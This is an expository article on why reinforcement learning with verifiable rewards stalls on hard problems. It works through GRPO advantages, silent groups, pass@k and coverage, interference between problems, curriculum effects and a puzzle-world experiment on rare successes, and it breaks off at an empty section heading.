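# Performance plateaus in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and whether rare successes can break them

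## Outcome-reward training, plateaus and the claim about rare successes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. The training uses no worked solutions and does not grade the model's reasoning.

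The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on how to train open language models further after their initial training on text. Its recipe kept the setup of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a second network that scores answers, with a function that checks them. The method suits mathematics problems with a definite answer and programming tasks with tests. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, an online reference book, adds formal proofs, tool use and agent environments.

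On hard problems, this training often stalls, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The usual explanation is that the model solves them so rarely that the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If so, a few successes, whether by luck or with help, should get learning started again. Following a single training step helps explain why this is plausible and where it might go wrong.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 complete answers to each of 32 questions in every training step. Each answer is an attempt (also called a rollout, trajectory or sample), and the attempts at one question in one step form a group. The attempts in a group differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

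A rule-based program then checked every attempt. A mathematics answer had to appear in a fixed format, for instance inside a box, so that the program could find it and compare it with the known solution. Code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for following the required layout, but did not reward the quality of the reasoning. A success is therefore any attempt whose final answer passes the check, even if its reasoning is wrong. Over the course of 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

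Between the check and the update comes the advantage, a number saying how strongly the algorithm should push an attempt's probability up or down. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of roughly the model's own size to predict the reward, and derives the advantage from that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of its own group. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

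$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Every token of the attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage, so a clever step and a blunder on the same page get the same push. The update then changes the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes keep it from going too far at once: a clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and a penalty, which some recipes omit, discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

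In a group of eight attempts where one succeeds, with reward 1, and seven fail, with reward 0, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The seven negative values sum to about −2.65, which cancels the success's positive value.

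These figures use the standard deviation that divides by $G$, the formula given in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead gives +2.47 and −0.35. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) skips the division by the standard deviation, which gives +0.875 and −0.125, but the signs are the same in all three versions.

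If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, and so is every reward minus the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and all eight advantages are exactly 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight attempts succeed. In either case, the group contributes nothing to the update except through the drift penalty, if there is one.

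When all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO does not penalize the model, because it judges each answer only against the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, however many of the attempts were wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed this in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* with a variant of GRPO that ranks the failures in an all-failure group and gives them graded advantages.

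Silent groups are common enough to matter. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) sampled 64 attempts per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The model failed all 64 attempts on 147 problems, about 7%. With groups of eight, all eight attempts at such a problem will fail at almost every step.

### Pass@1, pass@k and coverage

The success rate $p$ is the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. Averaged over a set of problems it becomes pass@1, the figure that most benchmark tables show. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single problem with independent attempts,

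$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem with a success rate of 1% has a pass@8 of about 8%, a pass@64 of about 47% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and plugging an estimate of it into this formula gives answers that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out. The standard remedy is to sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and compute the chance that $k$ of those $n$, drawn without replacement, include a success:

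$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in 64 attempts this puts pass@8 at 12.5%, where the naive formula gives 11.8%.

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage can far exceed pass@1. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% at least once with 250 attempts each. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that expected coverage after $k$ attempts equals pass@k averaged over the problems.

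Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different coverage. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With more attempts, the first model's coverage approaches 100%, while the second's stays at 50%.

### Three kinds of plateau

"Training has plateaued" can mean that a run's average score has stopped rising, that one problem remains unsolved, or that coverage has stopped growing.

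The average score is what people usually plot. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of computing power: slow at first, then steep, then flat near a ceiling. In the notation of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the score after spending compute $C$ is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

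with $R_0$ the initial score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ the steepness.

The ceiling is harder to observe than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the curve typically flattens only in a late stage that most runs lack the compute to reach, and that several groups instead fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute. On such a line, each doubling of compute gives the same gain, so performance plotted against training steps on a linear scale looks like it is reaching a plateau while the model is still improving. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, came within about the first 500 steps, but that pattern alone does not show that the model had reached a ceiling.

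The average score can also plateau near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training on programming tasks that the starting model had never fully solved. After a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test passed, the reward switched to all or nothing. For about 450 steps, the model passed all of a task's tests less than 1% of the time, and then its score climbed quickly.

The field as a whole has kept improving despite these plateaus. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) reports a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system was built from a checkpoint that had already gone through RLVR, but in the final training stage it learned to imitate another model's solutions, with no reinforcement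 learning specific to code.

A model's average success rate can rise while its performance on a particular problem stays flat. Zhu and colleagues describe problems that stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solved, and they measure the step at which the first success appears. But in one short stretch of training on 1,024 problems, about 120 problems went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one, while about 116 went from at least one success to none. Many of these changes may be due to chance in sampling, and a first success does not mean the model has learned to solve the problem.

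A plateau in coverage means that the set of problems a model can solve at all stops growing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this a subject of dispute by comparing trained models with their starting models at large $k$, and concluded that the starting models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that later work reports a rise in pass@1, while pass@k at large $k$ gains little or even falls. For example, if training lifts five problems out of ten from a success rate of 40% to 90% and leaves the other five at zero, pass@1 more than doubles, from 20% to 45%, but coverage at large $k$ does not change.

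### The claim in three versions

The idea that rare successes can break a plateau contains three statements, and the evidence tests them separately:

1. Necessity: the model cannot learn a problem until an attempt at it succeeds.
2. Sufficiency: a few successes are enough for the model to learn that problem.
3. Transfer: what the model learns from those successes carries over to other problems.

Rare successes seem to be necessary for breaking a plateau because a group of responses that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) states this for a simplified model with one problem and two possible responses, one right and one wrong. Under GRPO without a drift penalty, the policy in this model does not change until a group contains both responses. *POPE* (2026) concludes that when pass@k on a problem is near zero, larger batches of problems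 and longer training do not lead to progress on it.

But a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update from one can change the success rate on another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this in a puzzle world with very small models. Each puzzle pairs an obstacle with a default tool, such as a chest with a key, but sometimes the default stops working and the model has to switch to another tool. In one run, the model never tried the alternative on a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch on the others. So it is safer to claim only that, for a model to learn a skill, some attempt on some problem in the training set has to succeed by using it.

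Whether a few successes are enough depends on how many "a few" is. In the same puzzle world, the useful count was the number of groups containing at least one attempt that switched tools and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80. These numbers come from tiny models learning a single skill, so they can't be assumed to hold for a large model doing mathematics.

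Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, directly challenge the assumption that a model can learn any problem on which it earns a reward. They found that on a substantial share of problems with an initial success rate below 10%, models kept producing correct attempts during training but did not improve. In *DRIVE* (2025), a study of competitive programming, a model trained on a single hard problem for 60 steps still performed poorly. This is weaker evidence that earning rewards is not enough for learning, since a shortage of successes could explain it just as well.

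The evidence on transfer is mixed. When a run in the puzzle world learned to switch tools, it nearly always learned to do so for all nine tested rules. *DRIVE* reports that learning one hard programming problem can help on other hard ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports weaker evidence of transfer from a small training run on physics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Yang gave the model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on that same problem, and supplying the setups did not demonstrably improve performance on held-out problems beyond plain training.

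What the claim requires depends on the kind of plateau. Freeing a single stuck problem requires only sufficiency. Raising a flat average on held-out problems requires transfer, because the model never trains on those problems. For coverage, the answer depends on the number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in two, pass@256 jumps from about 23% to practically 100%, which looks like a new ability, but pass@10,000 was already above 99.99% before training. If no realistic number of attempts would have produced a success, the model has no success of its own to reinforce on that problem, and progress there has to come from transfer or outside help.

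## What the mathematics of the update predicts

As a problem gets harder, GRPO gets less training signal from it. The advantage formula and elementary probability give the size of this drop in terms of the success rate $p$ and the group size $G$.

### How often a group is silent

If the attempts in a group are independent, all $G$ of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a silent group is therefore

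$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The share of groups of eight that provide no learning signal rises from less than 1% at a success rate of 50% to about 66% at 5% and about 92% at 1%.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applies the formula to a real model, a checkpoint with a pass@1 of 2%, and calculates that 85% of groups of eight would be silent. This assumes a 2% success rate on every problem. If success rates vary between problems but have the same average, more groups are silent. For example, if the model always solved 2% of the problems and never solved the rest, every group would be silent.

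Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used a realistic spread of difficulty, taken from 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math collection, each with 64 recorded attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The formula gives a silent share of 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Silent groups come from easy problems as well as hard ones. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

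If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, according to *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026). The paper's bound implies that about $3/p$ attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is 300 attempts at a success rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

Success rates this low arise easily when a solution has many steps. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) considers a task in which all $H$ steps must be right and the model gets each one right with probability $\varepsilon$, so that $p = \varepsilon^H$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $H = 10$, $p$ is about 0.1%, and the first success takes about 128 groups of eight attempts on average. With twenty steps, it takes about 131,000 groups.

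### How strong the signal is

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed. The standard deviation of the rewards is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each success then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For every attempt there is a direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more probable (the gradient of its log-probability). The update averages these directions, weighted by the advantages. Bay and Yearick show that the average simplifies to

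$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the mean direction of the successes and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the failures. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one success and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four.

Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the length of the update, which is exact only when the difference $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ has length one, as it does in their one-parameter model. In a real network, the length of that difference varies from group to group. When there is only one success, $\bar{s}_+$ also includes everything incidental about that attempt, such as its wording or a lucky mistake.

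*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) instead measures the signal by the sum of the squared advantages. This sum is $G-1$ for every mixed group, whether it has one success or an even split. By this measure, difficulty affects only how often mixed groups occur.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success a large weight, $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64. In a very large group, the share of successes is close to $p$, so each success has a weight of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 10 at a success rate of 1% and 32 at 0.1%. Small groups never reach these weights because even one success is a large share of the group, such as one in eight in a group of eight.

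Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by $\sigma$. A success then has an advantage of $1 - k/G$, which is always below 1, and the update becomes $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. *PATS* (2026) derives the average of $\sigma^2$ over random groups as $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$. With division, the factor is $\sigma$ instead, and its average approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. When the success rate falls from 50% to 1%, the signal therefore weakens about 5-fold with division and about 25-fold without it.

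In effect, the algorithm maximizes the success rate $p$ without division, and $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with division and large groups. The second curve is steep near 0 and near 1, so one percentage point of improvement counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%. Small groups lose much of this benefit. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a success rate of 5%, a group of eight gets 54% of the large-group signal. At that success rate, a group needs 69 attempts to reach 95% of the signal, compared with 11 at a success rate of 50%.

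They also simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with division and 88% without. Some of that gap may come from step size, because $\sigma$ is at least twice $\sigma^2$, so division lengthens every step at a given learning rate.

### Many small groups or a few large ones

Suppose we make 8,000 attempts, all on problems with the same success rate. The table compares 1,000 groups of eight with 125 groups of 64. The last two columns average $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ over all groups, including silent ones.

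| Success rate | Group size | Groups with a success | Mean signal, divided | Mean signal, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 77 of 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.0087 |
| 1% | 64 | 59 of 125 | 0.067 | 0.0097 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 8.0 of 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.00087 |
| 0.1% | 64 | 7.8 of 125 | 0.0078 | 0.00098 |

At a 1% success rate, the budget yields about 80 successes whatever the group size. Large groups tend to contain more of them, so fewer groups have any. At 0.1%, the budget yields only about eight successes, and they almost never fall in the same group, so group size hardly affects the number of groups with a success.

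With division, though, group size does affect the weight. At a 0.1% success rate, the mean signal is about three times as strong in groups of 64, although it comes from the same eight or so successes. The signal from a problem with a 50% success rate barely changes with group size, so in a batch of mixed difficulty, larger groups shift weight toward the hard problems. Without division, group size makes little difference by either measure.

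Advice to use larger groups on hard problems usually assumes a fixed number of groups. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) calculates that at a success rate $p$ of 1%, a group of 16 contains no successes about 85% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. To keep that share below a fixed level, the group size must grow as $1/p$. *sGPO* (2026) similarly suggests $G = 1/p$, the size at which a group contains one success on average, though about 37% of groups that size on a hard problem still contain none. Both calculations are right about a single group, but if the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups mean fewer groups.

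When the total number of attempts is fixed, moderately large groups have generally done best in experiments on ordinary problem sets. With 1,024 attempts per step, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the best group size on GSM8K was 32 at nearly every point in training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best size was mostly 64 and rose to 128 with larger budgets. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested sizes from 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that small groups did best with little computing power and large ones with more. These sets contain many problems of medium difficulty, where almost every group includes both successes and failures, and a larger group mainly makes the comparison less noisy. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems with a 0.1% success rate. On a rare skill,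 Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the number of groups with a success predicted learning better than the number of attempts did.

### How a rare correct method can lose ground

A problem often has several correct solution methods, and training can make one of them less likely while the problem's success rate rises. Let $m$ be the total probability of a correct answer and $t$ the probability of a correct answer by one rare method. A mixed group that contains no example of the rare method changes the model without rewarding that method. To find the probability of such a group, start with the chance that no attempt uses the rare method, then subtract the two silent cases:

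$$(1-t)^G - (m-t)^G - (1-m)^G$$

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula and shows that its value peaks at an intermediate group size. Small groups often give no learning signal, and large groups usually include the rare method. Many groups of intermediate size contain both correct and incorrect answers but not the rare method.

The next table gives the formula's values for a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, using the rare method in one of every ten successes ($m = 0.3$, $t = 0.03$). It also shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

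| Group size | Mixed group misses the rare method | Pass@1 after training | Pass@256 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 64% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 73% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 61% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 38% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 is lowest at the group size where the formula peaks, but the match depends partly on the values chosen for $m$ and $t$. With $m = 0.5$ and $t = 0.05$, the peak moves to a group size of five. Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the pattern is similar. They explain the result for groups of two by saying that many silent groups leave the model little changed. This seems incomplete, because that model's pass@1 rose from 10.9% to 36.2%, nearly as much as in the other runs.

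Missing a method is harmful because probabilities must add up to one. Consider a model that chooses between a common correct method with probability $c$, a rare correct method with probability $t$, and a wrong answer with probability $w$. It computes these probabilities with a softmax, which turns a score for each option into a probability. A mixed group without the rare method raises the common method's score and lowers the wrong answer's by the same amount, $\eta\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rare method's score stays the same, but its probability changes by about

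$$-\eta\,\sigma\,t\,(c - w)$$

The rare method becomes less likely relative to the common method throughout training. Its own probability rises slightly at first, while the wrong answer is the most likely, and starts to fall once the common method overtakes the wrong answer. The rare method therefore loses probability mostly when the model is already doing well on the problem.

Plyusov and colleagues derive a similar result for a model with many possible answers and simulate it with 128,000 answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. At intermediate group sizes, however, some correct answers became less likely, and together these had started with most of the probability of a correct answer.

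Larger groups do not remove the imbalance. As *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out, a model samples each option in proportion to its current probability, so on average the most likely correct option gets the most reinforcement. To counter this, *F-GRPO* multiplies all of a group's advantages by $(1 - k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ of the group's $G$ samples succeed. This weakens updates from groups that are already succeeding. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group of eight with seven successes keeps 35% of its weight and a group with one success keeps 94%. In groups of eight, this method raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%.

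### Whether training can leave the starting model's range

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that RLVR cannot give a model correct answers that the starting model could never produce. A model's support on a problem is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. The theorem states that the support after RLVR lies within the starting model's support, because a correct answer with probability zero never appears in a group, earns no reward, and stays at zero. As $k$ goes to infinity, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the starting model's.

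For language models, the theorem is true but nearly vacuous, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero. Every possible text is therefore in the support of every model, and pass@k tends to 100% for both models as k grows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, such as $10^{-4}$, below which an answer is unlikely to appear in a realistic number of attempts.

The definition applies the threshold to individual texts, but it makes sense only for whole classes of answers, such as all those that reach the right result or use a given method. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$, so even a model's most typical long solution falls far below the threshold.

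A second theorem limits how much probability an update can move to answers below the threshold. Without added exploration, the limit is at least $\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). With $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is at least 14%. A limit of $10^{-4}$ would require $\delta$ below $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and many recipes don't penalize divergence at all.

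However, the same paper also shows that with a drift penalty of strength $1/\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of success by $e^\beta$. With a penalty of 0.1, a success rate of $10^{-4}$ would rise to about 69%. With no penalty, the ideal model keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, and succeeds every time. So when the success rate is tiny, the obstacle is finding the successes, not the objective itself.

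The limit therefore comes from the sampling budget. At a success rate of $10^{-4}$, ten visits to a problem with 16 attempts each have a 1.6% chance of producing any success, and reaching a 95% chance takes nearly 1,900 visits. *SAGE* (2026) restates the theorem in these terms, for answers too rare to appear within the budget of attempts. But a skill that is useful on many problems can appear in any of the attempts on those problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled about 5.3 million attempts during its training.

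The success rate also changes during training. An answer that is too unlikely to be sampled at step 1 may be sampled by step 1,000 if other updates have made it more likely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training favors answers that are already likely and can narrow the model's range, while prolonged training can widen it. Wu and colleagues have softened the title of their paper from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

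### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, work out how much an update on one problem changes the model's answers to another. Suppose the model trains on an attempt $y$ at problem $x$ with advantage $A$ and a small learning rate $\eta$. The log-probability of an answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ then changes by about

$$\eta\,A\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x')\big]$$

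where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The term in brackets is a dot product, positive if the parameter changes that favor $y$ also favor $y'$ and negative if they conflict. Reinforcing a success therefore helps other answers with a positive dot product and harms those with a negative one. For a failure, the effects are reversed.

Under this formula, the model can get better at a problem before it has ever solved it, and it can also get worse at a problem without attempting it. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied the harmful case in reinforcement learning in *Ray Interference* (2019), before RLVR existed. An agent collects its own training data, so it gets more useful data on whatever it already does well. If progress on one thing also interferes with another, the agent learns one thing at a time and passes through a series of plateaus, even where learning everything at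 once would be faster.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that RLVR does the same. Most successes come from problems the model can already solve, and the resulting updates make correct answers to harder problems less likely, so the harder problems produce even fewer successes. The silent-group formula implies that this feedback slows, since a problem that the model always solves stops contributing updates, but by then the model may already have become worse at the harder problems.

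To test this, they tracked the probability the model gave to correct solutions written by an earlier version of it. Larger falls in that probability went with larger losses in pass@128. This is a correlation, and the measure is imperfect because a model that learns to word its solutions differently will give its old wording a lower probability even if it solves just as many problems.

A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that coverage can shrink across problems. Each maze had only one accepted route, so a model could not lose coverage by dropping an alternative route. Pass@k at large $k$ still fell early in training. When updates from successful groups were weakened, it fell less, and final pass@256 ranged from 76% to 97% across group sizes, compared with 67% to 77% for plain GRPO.

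### When easier problems make harder ones learnable

Training on one problem can also help the model solve another. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task where this happens. The model, a small transformer, starts from a state and applies $L$ given operations in order, and the reward depends only on the final state. The model can already carry out each operation, but it has to learn which one comes next. That skill is the same for short and long problems.

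Let $d$ be the number of possible states and $\Delta$ the model's margin on a single step: the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Once the model can tell the right operation from the others clearly enough, its success rate on problems of length $L$ is about

$$\frac{1}{d} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Delta^L$$

and the training signal is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. The first factor is tiny when the model rarely gets through all the steps, and the second is tiny when it hardly ever makes a mistake. With a margin of 0.9, $\Delta^L$ is 0.59 for five steps but 0.009 for 45. Raising the margin to 0.99 lifts the 45-step figure to 0.64.

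Short problems can therefore train the skill that long problems need, provided that they still give a signal when the long ones begin to. In practice the margin is also smaller on longer problems, because the model has more operations to choose from. Huang and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the ratio between successive lengths in the training set:

- If the ratio is moderate, the next length starts to improve while the model is still making mistakes on the current one. Both give a signal for a while, and any plateau is comparatively short.
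- If the ratio is very large, the model has to become almost perfect on the current length before the next one gives any usable signal. By then the current length gives very little signal itself, so the margin creeps up and the success rate on the next length stays flat for a long time. When it finally begins to rise, it rises quickly.

If the training set contains only long problems, the signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially with problem length. The model still succeeds about $1/d$ of the time, but nearly all of these successes are lucky guesses in which mistakes happened to lead to the right final state. Rewarding them teaches the model almost nothing about choosing operations. In this setting, rare successes do not end the plateau even if they keep occurring, but supervised training on every intermediate step does.

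Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the task with 96 states. When they trained on a mix of problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, the model improved on the shorter problems first and then on the longer ones, with only short plateaus. When the mix contained only lengths 5 and 35, the success rate at length 35 stayed near zero throughout, even though those problems were shorter than the longest ones in the first mix.

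They also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, using groups of eight and 1,000 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved a test problem when trained only on five-digit numbers, but it passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three- or four-digit numbers. When the training mix had small gaps between digit lengths, accuracy on each length rose soon after accuracy on the one before it. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero to the end. This fits the predicted plateau but does not show the predicted jump. For the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the mix with large gaps also went up to 18 digits instead of 10, so its hardest problems were harder regardless of the gaps.

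### What the derivations assume

The formulas for silent groups treat attempts as independent draws with a fixed success rate. Bay and Yearick's count of 43%, against a predicted 44%, suggests that this is a good approximation for single-answer tasks. *PATS* notes that it is less reliable for agents acting in an environment that behaves unpredictably or gives partial credit. The success rate also changes after every update, so a count based on the starting model can be too low for a problem the model is getting better at and too high for one it is getting worse at.

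The expression for the update holds for the first step after sampling, with rewards of 0 or 1. It leaves out clipping, the drift penalty and the reuse of older attempts, and common optimizers rescale the update again before applying it. The interference formula holds only for small steps, and for large models its dot products take too much compute to calculate across many pairs of problems. The derivation of how a rare method loses ground gives each option its own score, but a real model builds its solutions from shared parts, so rewarding a common method might strengthen a rare one that uses the same algebra.

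In Huang and colleagues' theory, problems differ only in length. They point out that hard problems in practice may require skills that no easier problem uses, or planning and search, and their theory covers neither.

The mathematics also does not determine how many successes a model needs. That number depends on how much of the difference between successful and failed attempts, $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$, comes from the skill and how much is accidental. This proportion cannot be calculated from $p$ and $G$ alone.

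## Experiments with artificial tasks

Artificial tasks let researchers measure how many successes a model needs, because the researchers decide what the model knows before reinforcement learning begins.

With an ordinary language model, nobody knows how often a given method appeared in the text it learned from. When training stalls, the method may have been missing, rare, or present but poorly rewarded. In an artificial task, researchers can make the method ten times rarer and change nothing else, so if training then stalls, rarity is the cause.

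### A puzzle world with a rare correct action

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained their models only on text they had written themselves. In their puzzle world, an obstacle like a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key works four times in five and the hammer never does. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game, so the player has to decide when to give up on the key.

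If a share $\nu$ of the locks have changed, the chance that a lock is one of them after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last try, the hammer succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice when $\pi$ is above 0.44. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

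The researchers had scripted players generate 9 million games and trained small transformers on them from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. One scripted player switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$. The other kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. By mixing the two, the researchers varied how often the games showed a player using the hammer after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, without a drift penalty or division by the standard deviation. An attempt earned a reward if the model left the room in time.

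When all the games came from the first player, the starting models chose the hammer 56% of the time after two failures, and reinforcement learning raised this to 77%. It also cut switching after a single failure from 22% to 10%. But when the hammer appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the games, the models did not learn to use it in any of 90 runs. Training instead reduced the starting model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

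These failed runs earned rewards throughout, because the key usually works. A skill can therefore fail to improve while the average score looks good, and the rewards the model earns strengthen the habit that keeps the skill rare.

At intermediate levels of rarity, a run learned the switch for almost all pairs of obstacle and tool or for none. The researchers tested nine such pairs, which they call rules. They counted a rule as learned when the model's probability of switching on it rose by more than five percentage points, and a run as having taken off when it learned more than half of the rules. Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and only 19 ended in between. Making the hammer rarer lowered the number of runs that took off, from 21 of 30 at the most common setting to 10 of 30 at the rarest setting where any took off. The same starting model could take off with one group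 size and fail with another.

How often a run had tried the hammer on a rule barely predicted whether it improved on that rule. One run, described earlier, learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried the alternative. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one pattern inside the model, "after the usual tool fails, try the other one", and that a success on any rule strengthens it. They have not looked inside the models to check this.

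The experiment's design favors this result. The late-switching player switched late on every rule, so the games made one general habit rare rather than hiding nine separate facts. All nine rules also appeared in the training problems, so the model carried the switch over to rules it had practiced without switching, which is easier than carrying it over to rules it had never seen in training.

### Counting successful groups

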